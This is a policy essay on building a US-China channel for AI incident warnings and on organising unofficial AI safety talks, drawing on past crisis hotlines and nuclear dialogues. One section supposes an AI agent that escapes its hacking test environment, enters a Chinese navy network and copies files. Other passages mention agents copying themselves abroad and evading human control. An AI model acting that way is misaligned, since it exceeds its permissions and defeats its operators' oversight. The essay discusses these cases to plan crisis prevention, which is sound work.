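1. A list of triggering events. "National security event" is too vague for an official to apply at three in the morning, and a government that has to decide during an incident will be tempted to decide that it needn't report. A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 was more specific. It required immediate notice of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with missile warning systems. An AI list could name effects in the same way, such as an AI system entering a military network without orders, or copying itself onto computers abroad when its operators cannot stop it. That would avoid the phrase "loss of control", which American and Chinese experts define differently.

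2. Named offices on duty day and night. Without them a warning can reach somebody who doesn't know what to do with it. When the first Soviet hotline message of the 1967 war arrived, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon and did not run on to the White House. The Treasury and a Chinese vice premier lead the AI talks, and neither commands any forces, so their duty officers would need a fast route to the two militaries. They would also need one to the AI companies, whose engineers may be the first to know.

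3. A message format. Both sides should translate the headings in advance: what happened, when, to which systems, whether it is still going on, what the sender is doing about it and what it wants the receiver to do. Otherwise officials lose hours drafting and translating, and may argue over a word. The form also needs a box for "not yet known", or senders will wait until they are certain.

4. A way to confirm that a message is real. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team in the unofficial AI talks, has already raised the danger of deepfakes on official lines. Officials could exchange codes in person and agree on a second route for checking. Without this, a forger could set off a false alarm, and a receiver could dismiss a true warning as a forgery. The equipment should also be separate from any network that the incident might have compromised.

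5. A rule for replying. The receiver should acknowledge the message within a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, without having to accept the sender's account. If nothing comes back, the sender can't tell whether nobody read the warning or whether the other side is preparing to retaliate. A duty officer must be able to send this acknowledgement without political approval, because in Beijing that approval may take days.

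6. Regular tests. An untested line may turn out to have a dead terminal or a list of people who changed jobs last year. Tests have a political use as well. If one side suddenly stops answering them, the other learns that something is wrong before it needs to send a real warning. Some exercises should go up to the officials who would make the decisions, since a test between operators shows only that the machines work.

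The September texts include none of these parts. That is normal for an announcement by leaders, and the 1963 hotline also needed a separate technical agreement. But most of the work remains, and much of it requires military staff.

### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China already have both communications equipment and signed agreements. Their presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. In 2014 the two countries signed memorandums on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour at sea, and in 2015 they added an annex on using the defence hotline in a crisis.

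On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally, but for hours no one took his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Prueher delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

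After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, a regular meeting on defence policy and the meetings on safety at sea. Its forces were firing missiles into the waters around the island at the time. American officials said that China also did not answer calls from the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the top US officer, General Mark Milley. Senior military contacts did not properly resume until after the presidents met in November 2023.

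On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. That day, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Diplomats kept talking, though, and the two countries' top foreign affairs officials met in Munich two weeks later.

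Chinese officials have publicly defended this conduct. After the United States shot down the balloon, the defence ministry said that the shooting had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. In Beijing's view, the United States had caused the problem, and accepting a call would have meant treating it as a shared one. The ministry made the same argument in 2022, when it blamed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

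Chinese officials and scholars also have a broader objection, that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to keep operating near China's coast. They have compared the lines to a seat belt that makes a reckless driver feel safe enough to go on speeding. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away. Li refused to meet Austin there because he was still under sanctions that Washington had imposed on him in 2018, when he headed the PLA department that develops weapons.

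Foreign analysts often explain China's silence by saying that PLA officers can't say anything of substance until the Party leadership has decided on a position, though Chinese officials rarely give this explanation. It fits the silence of 2001 best, because the collision took everyone by surprise. In 2022 China had days to prepare its response and announced the cancellations, so the silence that followed was clearly policy. Letting officers acknowledge a message without approval might help after a surprise, but not when China has decided not to respond.

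### An AI agent in a military network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes the test environment and enters a network that the Chinese navy uses to manage supplies. It copies some files before engineers in California notice and shut it down. Nobody ordered the intrusion. The Hugging Face hack that Bessent cited in September was a real case of this kind, except that its target was not military.

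Someone in Washington first has to find out about the incident. The company has to recognise what it has done and tell the government, though its lawyers may advise it to delay. Officials then have to decide whether the event is on the list. It qualifies if the list covers any unordered entry into a military network. If the list covers only "loss of control", the Americans may decide that the event does not qualify because the engineers eventually stopped the agent, while the Chinese experts' definition would include an agent that pursued an objective nobody intended.

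The duty office in Washington would then have to send something like this:

- when the agent entered the network and when the company shut it down
- which machines it reached, and what it copied, changed or deleted
- whether other copies may still be running, and how to recognise them
- which flaw in the software it used to get in
- a statement that no American agency ordered the intrusion, and the name of an official who can answer questions

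Washington would be most reluctant to disclose the flaw, the detail Beijing would most want, because American intelligence agencies may be using it elsewhere and would lose that access once the Chinese navy repaired it. Even the list of machines would show Beijing how much the Americans now know about the network. The files are also a problem, because Beijing could not verify a promise to delete them.

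Officials may therefore be tempted to stay silent. The Chinese might never notice the intrusion, and admitting it could bring sanctions on the company, a public scandal or retaliation. Early reports are also often wrong, which gives officials a defensible reason to wait. Beijing would have a further motive for silence in the same position. Lonergan notes that it also judges AI risks by what they mean for the security of the Party and its rule, and admitting that a Chinese system had escaped would embarrass the Party as well as the company.

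If the warning goes out, the Chinese duty officer acknowledges it and passes it to the navy, whose investigators have good reason to doubt it. A spy agency about to be exposed would send much the same message, and the intrusion looks like preparation for war because an enemy would want to know where the navy keeps its fuel and missiles. Americans would be just as suspicious if China warned them about a runaway Chinese agent. China-US Focus notes that US officials have already accused China of planting malicious software in American power, water and transport systems to have it ready for a conflict.

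Sending the message before the Chinese find the intrusion could make it more credible as evidence of an accident, because a spy who has not been caught has little reason to confess. Including details that the sender loses something by revealing, above all the flaw, could also help. Neither is proof, since an agency might give up one operation to protect another. But the investigators could check the times and machines against their own records, and if these matched, they would have a reason to hold off retaliating while they looked further, which is the most a channel can realistically provide.

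### The case against the channel, and the reply

Critics doubt that a hotline for AI incidents would help the US and China. China-US Focus judged the idea to be of "questionable value" in 2024, given the problems with earlier crisis lines. Critics argue that Beijing stops talking when tension is high, and a serious AI incident would raise tension. Neither government could verify what the other said over the line, so either could use it to pass off an attack as an accident or to gain time. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) also found mistrust to be a central obstacle, although the experts they cite saw room for agreed crisis procedures.

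China has taken some American calls in tense periods and refused others. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Milley called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Li took both calls. China was worried about American intentions and wanted the information. In 2001, 2022 and 2023, China refused to talk to show its anger over American actions. A warning that a dangerous program may be loose in a Chinese network is closer to the 2020 case, because China would need the information.

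A written notice is also easier for Beijing to accept than a telephone call, because no minister has to appear friendly and the duty officer can acknowledge it without conceding anything. This is a reason to copy the risk reduction centres, which handle routine messages every day, rather than set up a red telephone for emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related point about getting used to talking in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The two governments could begin with incidents that embarrass neither military, such as a criminal group using a stolen model against banks in both countries.

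Having economic officials run the AI talks may help keep a warning channel open, because China has usually cut military contacts first. But those officials are a poor choice for explaining a drone strike, and the planned memorandum between the two militaries would be a better basis for that.

The critics are probably right that in a confrontation over Taiwan, neither side would believe much of what it heard over the channel, and China might not answer at all. The channel is more likely to work in an ordinary month, when an accident could start a confrontation that neither government wanted. It would cost very little by military standards, and the two sides could learn within weeks whether it had a chance by sending a test message every day and checking whether the replies continued through the next arms sale or round of sanctions.

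## How to start talks on AI safety, step by step

The governments have announced a channel for AI incidents without saying what counts as an incident. Private experts could help define the term, and anyone planning new talks can learn from the nuclear and AI dialogues. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) also offer organisers a guide, *International AI safety dialogues*, based on research into similar events and their own experience.

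### Purpose and form

The nuclear dialogue began without clear objectives. Roberts calls it largely exploratory, which let the organisers pursue useful disagreements as they found them. The drawback became clear at the 2020 review, when the Americans were disappointed that official talks had not started and the Chinese replied that the best should not become the enemy of the good. Lewis Dunn, who took part in many of the meetings, advises organisers to state the purpose at the outset.

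One possible purpose of talks is to learn about the other country. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as adding that staying away would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade American officials to support the talks, but it would give a Chinese partner who read it a good reason not to take part.

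Another purpose is to improve safety practice. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said at a Brookings panel in October that technical exchanges could do this without binding either side. A group could also do preparatory work for an official agreement. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, Lucero argues that talks should try to solve a specific problem with a particular use of AI. He gives the example of fentanyl, where unofficial dialogues and police cooperation followed an agreement between the two presidents.

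It is probably best to start with a narrow purpose that serves both countries even if relations get worse, such as drafting a common form for reporting AI incidents. The governments need such a form, and companies could use it even if the official channel never opened.

The next choice is between official, mixed and unofficial talks. Official talks have permission from the top, which matters a great deal on the Chinese side, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the October panel. But private planners can't convene them, and the governments already have a dialogue. China-US Focus argues that unofficial and mixed talks remain important once official ones exist, partly because they can bring in scientists and companies. Dunn suggests that a mixed group explore options and pass them to officials, who would then confirm the information and negotiate specific actions.

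Company engineers would be especially careful in talks that included officials, because they have lawyers to answer to. So it makes sense to begin unofficially, brief both governments before and after each meeting, and invite a few officials once the participants know each other. The nuclear series developed in much the same way.

### Partners and participants

Each partner institution must be able to get participants permission to attend and get its reports read. In China, an institution that can do both is usually close to the state, which limits what its members can say. Lucero writes that China's leaders regard international AI talks as too important to leave to technical experts or company heads. An independent Chinese partner might be more candid but unable to bring anyone with influence.

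The most useful Chinese partner for a technical dialogue may be the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, rather than a military or diplomatic institute. It tests AI models and has persuaded several leading Chinese developers to sign voluntary safety commitments, so it already works with the people such talks need. For military subjects, the organisers would want a second Chinese partner with links to the PLA. The American side needs someone who can reach both the Pentagon and the Treasury, which leads the official dialogue.

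Engineers and scientists should make up a larger share of the delegations than they have in the military AI talks. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) points out that scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than political leaders are. At the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists drafted a statement first, and policy experts, including former heads of state, joined them for the second half. This order shields the technical work from politics but still brings in people with influence. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that Ya-Qin Zhang, the former Baidu president, said many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' results in making policy. He was a participant and named no policy, so organisers should not count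 on that much influence.

Company staff know most about how advanced systems fail, but their employers worry about what they might reveal. Organizers can reduce this risk by inviting people who test models or respond to incidents rather than those who train the models. Testers can describe failures in detail and usually know less about how to build a stronger system.

Serving officers make talks more cautious, so they are worth including only if the subject is military. Lucero notes that a president won't approve every use of a drone. An agreement on autonomous weapons would therefore depend on how each military applied it, and officers know how theirs would. Retired officers can start that discussion.

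Participants also need protection. At the 2020 review, both sides described the professional and sometimes personal risks of taking part, and Li Bin asked for political assurance that such dialogues are legal. Before sending invitations, organisers should check sanctions lists and export control rules, find out whether everyone can get a visa, and pick a country where both delegations feel safe.

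### Money and conditions

The nuclear dialogue depended on one government sponsor and ended when that sponsor withdrew. A new group should have at least two funders, none paying more than half, and funding promised for at least three years. Foundations often give shorter grants, so organisers may need to stagger them.

Government money is still useful, because an agency that pays for talks is more likely to read the reports and send good people. Organisers could use government money for research between meetings and private money for the meetings themselves. If the agency then withdrew, the talks would continue but get worse. Roberts's account suggests that losing the research would matter, since he thinks the nuclear series worked best with a steady pace and new analysis written for each meeting.

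The second lesson is to let unofficial talks go ahead whether or not official ones do. Washington made unofficial talks depend on official ones, but the experts who attend can't decide whether their government holds official talks. An unofficial AI dialogue with that condition would close when official talks broke down, just when it had become the only contact left.

A serious objection to talks without conditions is that a government can send experts, collect information and look responsible while promising nothing. China did this to some extent in the nuclear dialogue, where its experts received a missile defence briefing that Beijing had declined to take officially.

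Organisers can partly address this by setting conditions that participants can meet, such as a paper from each side before every meeting and the agreed mix of people. Officials can also withhold from unofficial meetings any briefing that the other government has refused to receive officially, which would reduce the reward for avoiding official talks. A government could still send excellent papers for years without committing to anything, but the talks would at least have produced the papers, and officials who wanted a commitment could press for it by other means.

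### Choosing topics

A topic has to interest both sides, and discussing it must not give either side something dangerous. Researchers have published ways to check whether a topic meets these two conditions.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for shared interests in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents by governments, companies and legal scholars. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance discussed, and graded the overlap. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that the two countries mostly differed.

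| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
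| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure rules; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries can differ widely even where the grades are moderate. Both favour evaluating AI models, for example, but the Chinese tests included hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while the American documents focused on whether a model made it easier to build a weapon. Two experts could agree that "chemical safety testing" is needed and have quite different tests in mind.

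Siddiqui and colleagues also suggest where to discuss each subject. Governments would discuss tests for national security dangers and how to keep advanced AI from non-state groups. Standards bodies could discuss reliability and simulated attacks on commercial products, and industry groups could discuss labelling AI-generated content. Unofficial talks would cover newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size and using AI to make other AI safer. The governments did discuss non-state groups in 2026, although there is no evidence that they got the idea from this study.

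The most practical advice on leaks comes from a 2024 IAPS brief by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams. They apply two tests. The first is whether a discussion would spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. The second is whether it would reveal how capable a country's AI systems are when its government wants to keep that secret. A participant might reveal this on purpose to build trust, or by accident while explaining something else.

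By these tests, fairly safe subjects include lessons from regulation, red lines, published research on risks, and most good practice for developers. Some technical work also passes, such as detecting abnormal behaviour and preventing accidents when several AI systems interact, because it does little to make a system more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, is riskier to discuss because it makes models both safer and more useful.

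Discussing even a harmless subject can leak information. If a company mentions that it has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models have become capable enough to pose it. Guest and Williams are less sure that such leaks would speed up an AI race. Formal models give conflicting results on this, and better information might correct an exaggerated fear of the other side as easily as create one.

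Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider joint technical work, which is riskier than conversation. They ask whether it could advance the most capable AI worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They apply these questions to four areas and judge two of them easier:

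- Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. It need not reveal anything new about the system, though inspectors in a data centre might notice how its owners protect it.
- Shared protocols write down what both sides already know, including what counts as an AI incident. The main danger is that governments or companies bend the rules in their own favour.
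- Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, is harder because people could also use it to build dangerous systems.
- Evaluations are harder too, because a good test often involves finding out how to get the best performance from a model.

These studies help rule topics out, but they don't show which remaining topics are worth an expert's time. Both 2025 studies state that they did not measure this. A planner should therefore also ask who would do anything differently if the group reached an answer. The two studies are also linked, because Saad Siddiqui helped lead both. He works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and he commented on the IAPS brief.

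### A safe topic and a risky one

The table applies the published tests to the incident form and to a much riskier proposal, joint work on measuring how well AI models can break into computer networks.

| Question | Whose test | Incident form | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both countries care? | Siddiqui and colleagues | Strong overlap on reliability, weak on disclosure rules | Moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities and evaluations |
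| Could it help someone build a more dangerous system? | IAPS and Bucknall and colleagues | Very unlikely, as the form needs little technical detail | Yes, because testers learn how to bring out a model's hacking skills |
| Could it reveal what a country's AI can do? | IAPS | Only if people cite unpublished incidents | Yes, since some advice is useful only to someone with a very capable model |
| Could it expose other secrets? | Bucknall and colleagues | Little, if the form leaves out network details | Yes, about the networks used in the tests |
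| Could a partner use it to do harm? | Bucknall and colleagues | Little, apart from writing the rules in its own favour | Yes, if testers get access to the other side's models or equipment |

The incident form passes if the group works only from public cases. Chan recommends a similar start, which he calls "selective sharing", for the official dialogue. Each delegation could fill in its own draft form for the same five incidents, such as the hack of Hugging Face that Bessent cited in September, and the two could then compare results. If one side thinks a case is serious enough to report and the other doesn't, they have found a difference that the governments will need to settle.

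Some risk would remain, because if one delegation kept returning to cyberattacks, the other might infer that the first delegation's country had models that had become better at them. The organisers can avoid this by choosing a range of cases in advance. They should also leave aside whether companies must report incidents by law, since the two countries' documents had little in common on disclosure rules.

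The hacking tests are a poor topic to start with, even though both countries care about the danger. To measure what a model can do at its best, testers try different instructions or extra training until it performs well, and those methods would be just as useful to an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues cite the discovery that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. Developers later built this testing technique into their products.

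The group could still discuss parts of the subject, such as who should carry out these tests, how independent the testers should be and how much access they need. Guest and Williams would also allow technical discussion of tests for whether a model can evade human control, for example by copying itself to an outside server, because a rival would find it harder to turn that ability into a weapon.

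That distinction looks less clear than it did in 2024. An AI agent may break out of its test environment by exploiting a software flaw, just as an attacker does to enter a network. Sheehan wants experts to discuss how to build closed test environments, or "sandboxes", that can contain advanced models. General design principles would be a good topic for these talks, but not the weaknesses of a particular company's sandbox.

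Guest and Williams warn against describing how a developer protects its model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, because a thief could use the description. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still develop general security standards together. A session titled "model security" could cover either, so a planner should approve a written description of each session, including what speakers will leave out.

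### Rules on disclosure and reporting

The simplest rule is that any technical information discussed must already be public. This is easy to understand and protects the participants, but it makes the talks less interesting, since the most useful warning may concern an unreleased system. Anyone who wants to discuss non-public information should get written clearance from their employer and, where necessary, their government. Each side should also have one person in the room who can stop a discussion without giving a reason.

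The nuclear dialogue offers a workable model for publicity. The two sides kept the discussions private and agreed on a brief news release, and the American organisers put short summaries on their websites. An AI group could also publish its working papers, which would let outsiders see whether it was making progress without learning who said what.

After each meeting, each delegation should hold its own debriefing. Guest and Williams suggest that this might help participants notice when they have overestimated the other side's abilities. Participants may hint at impressive secret projects that nobody in the room can verify.

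Both governments should then receive the same written report on the same day. Each delegation can add its own comments, but a shared text makes it harder for either side to claim an agreement that the other would deny. The report should include a question that officials can answer, such as whether they could use the draft incident form and what they would change. Even a short reply would be better evidence of influence than is available for most existing talks. Participants need to know before they come that both governments will receive a report.

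Organisers should also keep their records in one place. Roberts notes that no single source holds all the nuclear project's reports. Dunn complains that the meetings kept revisiting the same issues instead of building on earlier insights. A complete archive would help participants build on past discussions and help newcomers catch up faster.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of this advice comes from talks about nuclear weapons, and AI differs from them in several ways that affect it.

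Private companies hold much of the important knowledge about AI. In the nuclear dialogue, governments could bring most of the necessary expertise by sending officers, diplomats and weapons scientists. An AI dialogue limited to such people would lack much of what the companies know. The companies also compete with each other, so an engineer may have to keep secrets from another American in the room. Chinese company heads, unlike American ones, can't safely contradict national policy in public.

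AI also changes far faster than nuclear forces. In the October panel report, China Daily cites a Bloomberg estimate that the best Chinese models were about 15 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after a release in September. What an expert learned at a spring meeting could have been out of date by autumn. Research dates quickly too. Siddiqui and colleagues relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor had rescinded by the time their study came out. The nuclear experts spent years on basic terms, but an AI group would have to publish rough definitions within months and keep revising them.

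AI capability is harder to count than warheads. Outsiders disagree about how many warheads China has, but they know what they are counting. A benchmark score doesn't show what an army has done with a model or what a company has yet to release, and anyone with the weights can copy the model. This is one reason not to treat AI talks as arms control. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the October panel that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

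The hardest difference between nuclear weapons and AI concerns rank. China could accept a much smaller nuclear force than the United States because a few surviving missiles seemed enough. Li Bin proposed a bargain on that basis, in which the United States would not undermine China's ability to retaliate and China would not seek equal numbers. Nobody knows how much AI would be enough, so neither country is willing to be second. According to Lucero, many Chinese experts suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China in second place. Any proposal to slow down or set limits will meet this suspicion, while an incident form leaves both countries free to compete.

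Safety and capability are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that it could do this because the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons. Some AI safety methods cannot be separated as cleanly from a system's capabilities.

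Lessons from nuclear talks about people apply to AI talks better than lessons about weapons. Experts need several meetings before they speak openly, the same word can mean different things in the two countries, and Chinese participants need permission from above. Invented scenarios in which nobody knows whose system failed have worked in both nuclear and AI talks. But AI talks can't move as slowly as the nuclear meetings did, and participants can't expect a fact about the other side's forces to stay true for ten years.

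### A first year

These differences create a problem because trust takes years to build and the technology changes in months. If a new AI group met twice a year, its members would need two to three and a half years to get to know each other, assuming they did so no faster than the nuclear experts. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua group already know each other, so a working group within it, or within the International Dialogues on AI Safety, could start with people who trust each other.

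An existing organisation can also provide staff, accounts and legal help. The Safe AI Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. But an established group has its own habits and friendships, and may resist newcomers or a change of subject. If it won't admit company engineers, for example, starting a new group may be worth the delay.

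The following plan is only an illustration, and the division between items is invented. Its total of $454,000 is twice the nuclear dialogue's average of $227,000 per meeting. That average is not adjusted to today's prices, but many of the nuclear meetings were much larger.

| Months | Work | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agree on the purpose and rules with an existing group, take legal advice and ask both governments what they could use | Organisers | $30,000 |
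| 3 | Compare definitions of an AI incident online | 12 | $10,000 |
| 5 | Meet for three days in a third country and apply each side's draft form to five public incidents | 24 | $130,000 |
| 6–9 | Write papers in American–Chinese pairs on the cases where the drafts disagree, then combine the forms | 8 authors | $64,000 |
| 10 | Meet again and try out the joint form in an invented crisis | 24, with up to 4 official observers | $140,000 |
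| 11–12 | Send the form to both governments, publish it and decide whether to continue | Organisers | $10,000 |
| All year | Employ a part-time coordinator on each side | 2 | $70,000 |

Each delegation of 12 could include four people who test AI systems (at least two of them from companies), two specialists in responding to cyber incidents, two lawyers, two former officials, a retired officer and an organiser. If serving officials observe the second meeting, it becomes Track 1.5, and the organisers should tell everyone beforehand.

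The organisers should also raise about $227,000 as a reserve, enough for one more meeting, so that they would have time to replace a funder who left. By the end of the year, the group would have met in person only twice, so nobody should expect much candour from people who had not met before. The form would still be useful to the governments.

### Signs of failure, and when to stop

The nuclear dialogue showed signs of trouble years before it ended, and an AI group should watch for similar ones:

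- Participants repeat old arguments. Roberts heard Chinese positions on arms control that had not changed since the 1990s.
- They start to sound like their leaders. In the later nuclear meetings, Chinese complaints about missile defence closely followed President Putin's.
- Senior people or engineers send substitutes, or company staff miss two meetings in a row.
- Nobody writes anything between meetings.
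- Officials accept the reports but never ask a question about them.
- A partner can't offer a date for the next meeting and won't explain why.

One of these signs alone may mean only that people are busy. If several appear together, the organisers should first try a smaller group or a new subject, since the nuclear talks had both good and bad sessions on the same day.

They should also agree on stopping rules before the first meeting, while nobody has a grievance. The group could suspend its work at once if someone leaked sensitive technical information or a government detained a participant. It could close if one side failed to produce its papers for two meetings in a row, or if after two years neither government could name any of the group's work that it had used. A breakdown in official talks should not be a reason to stop. If the group does close, the coordinators should keep the archive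 and the contact list so that whoever tries again doesn't have to spend the first few years on introductions.
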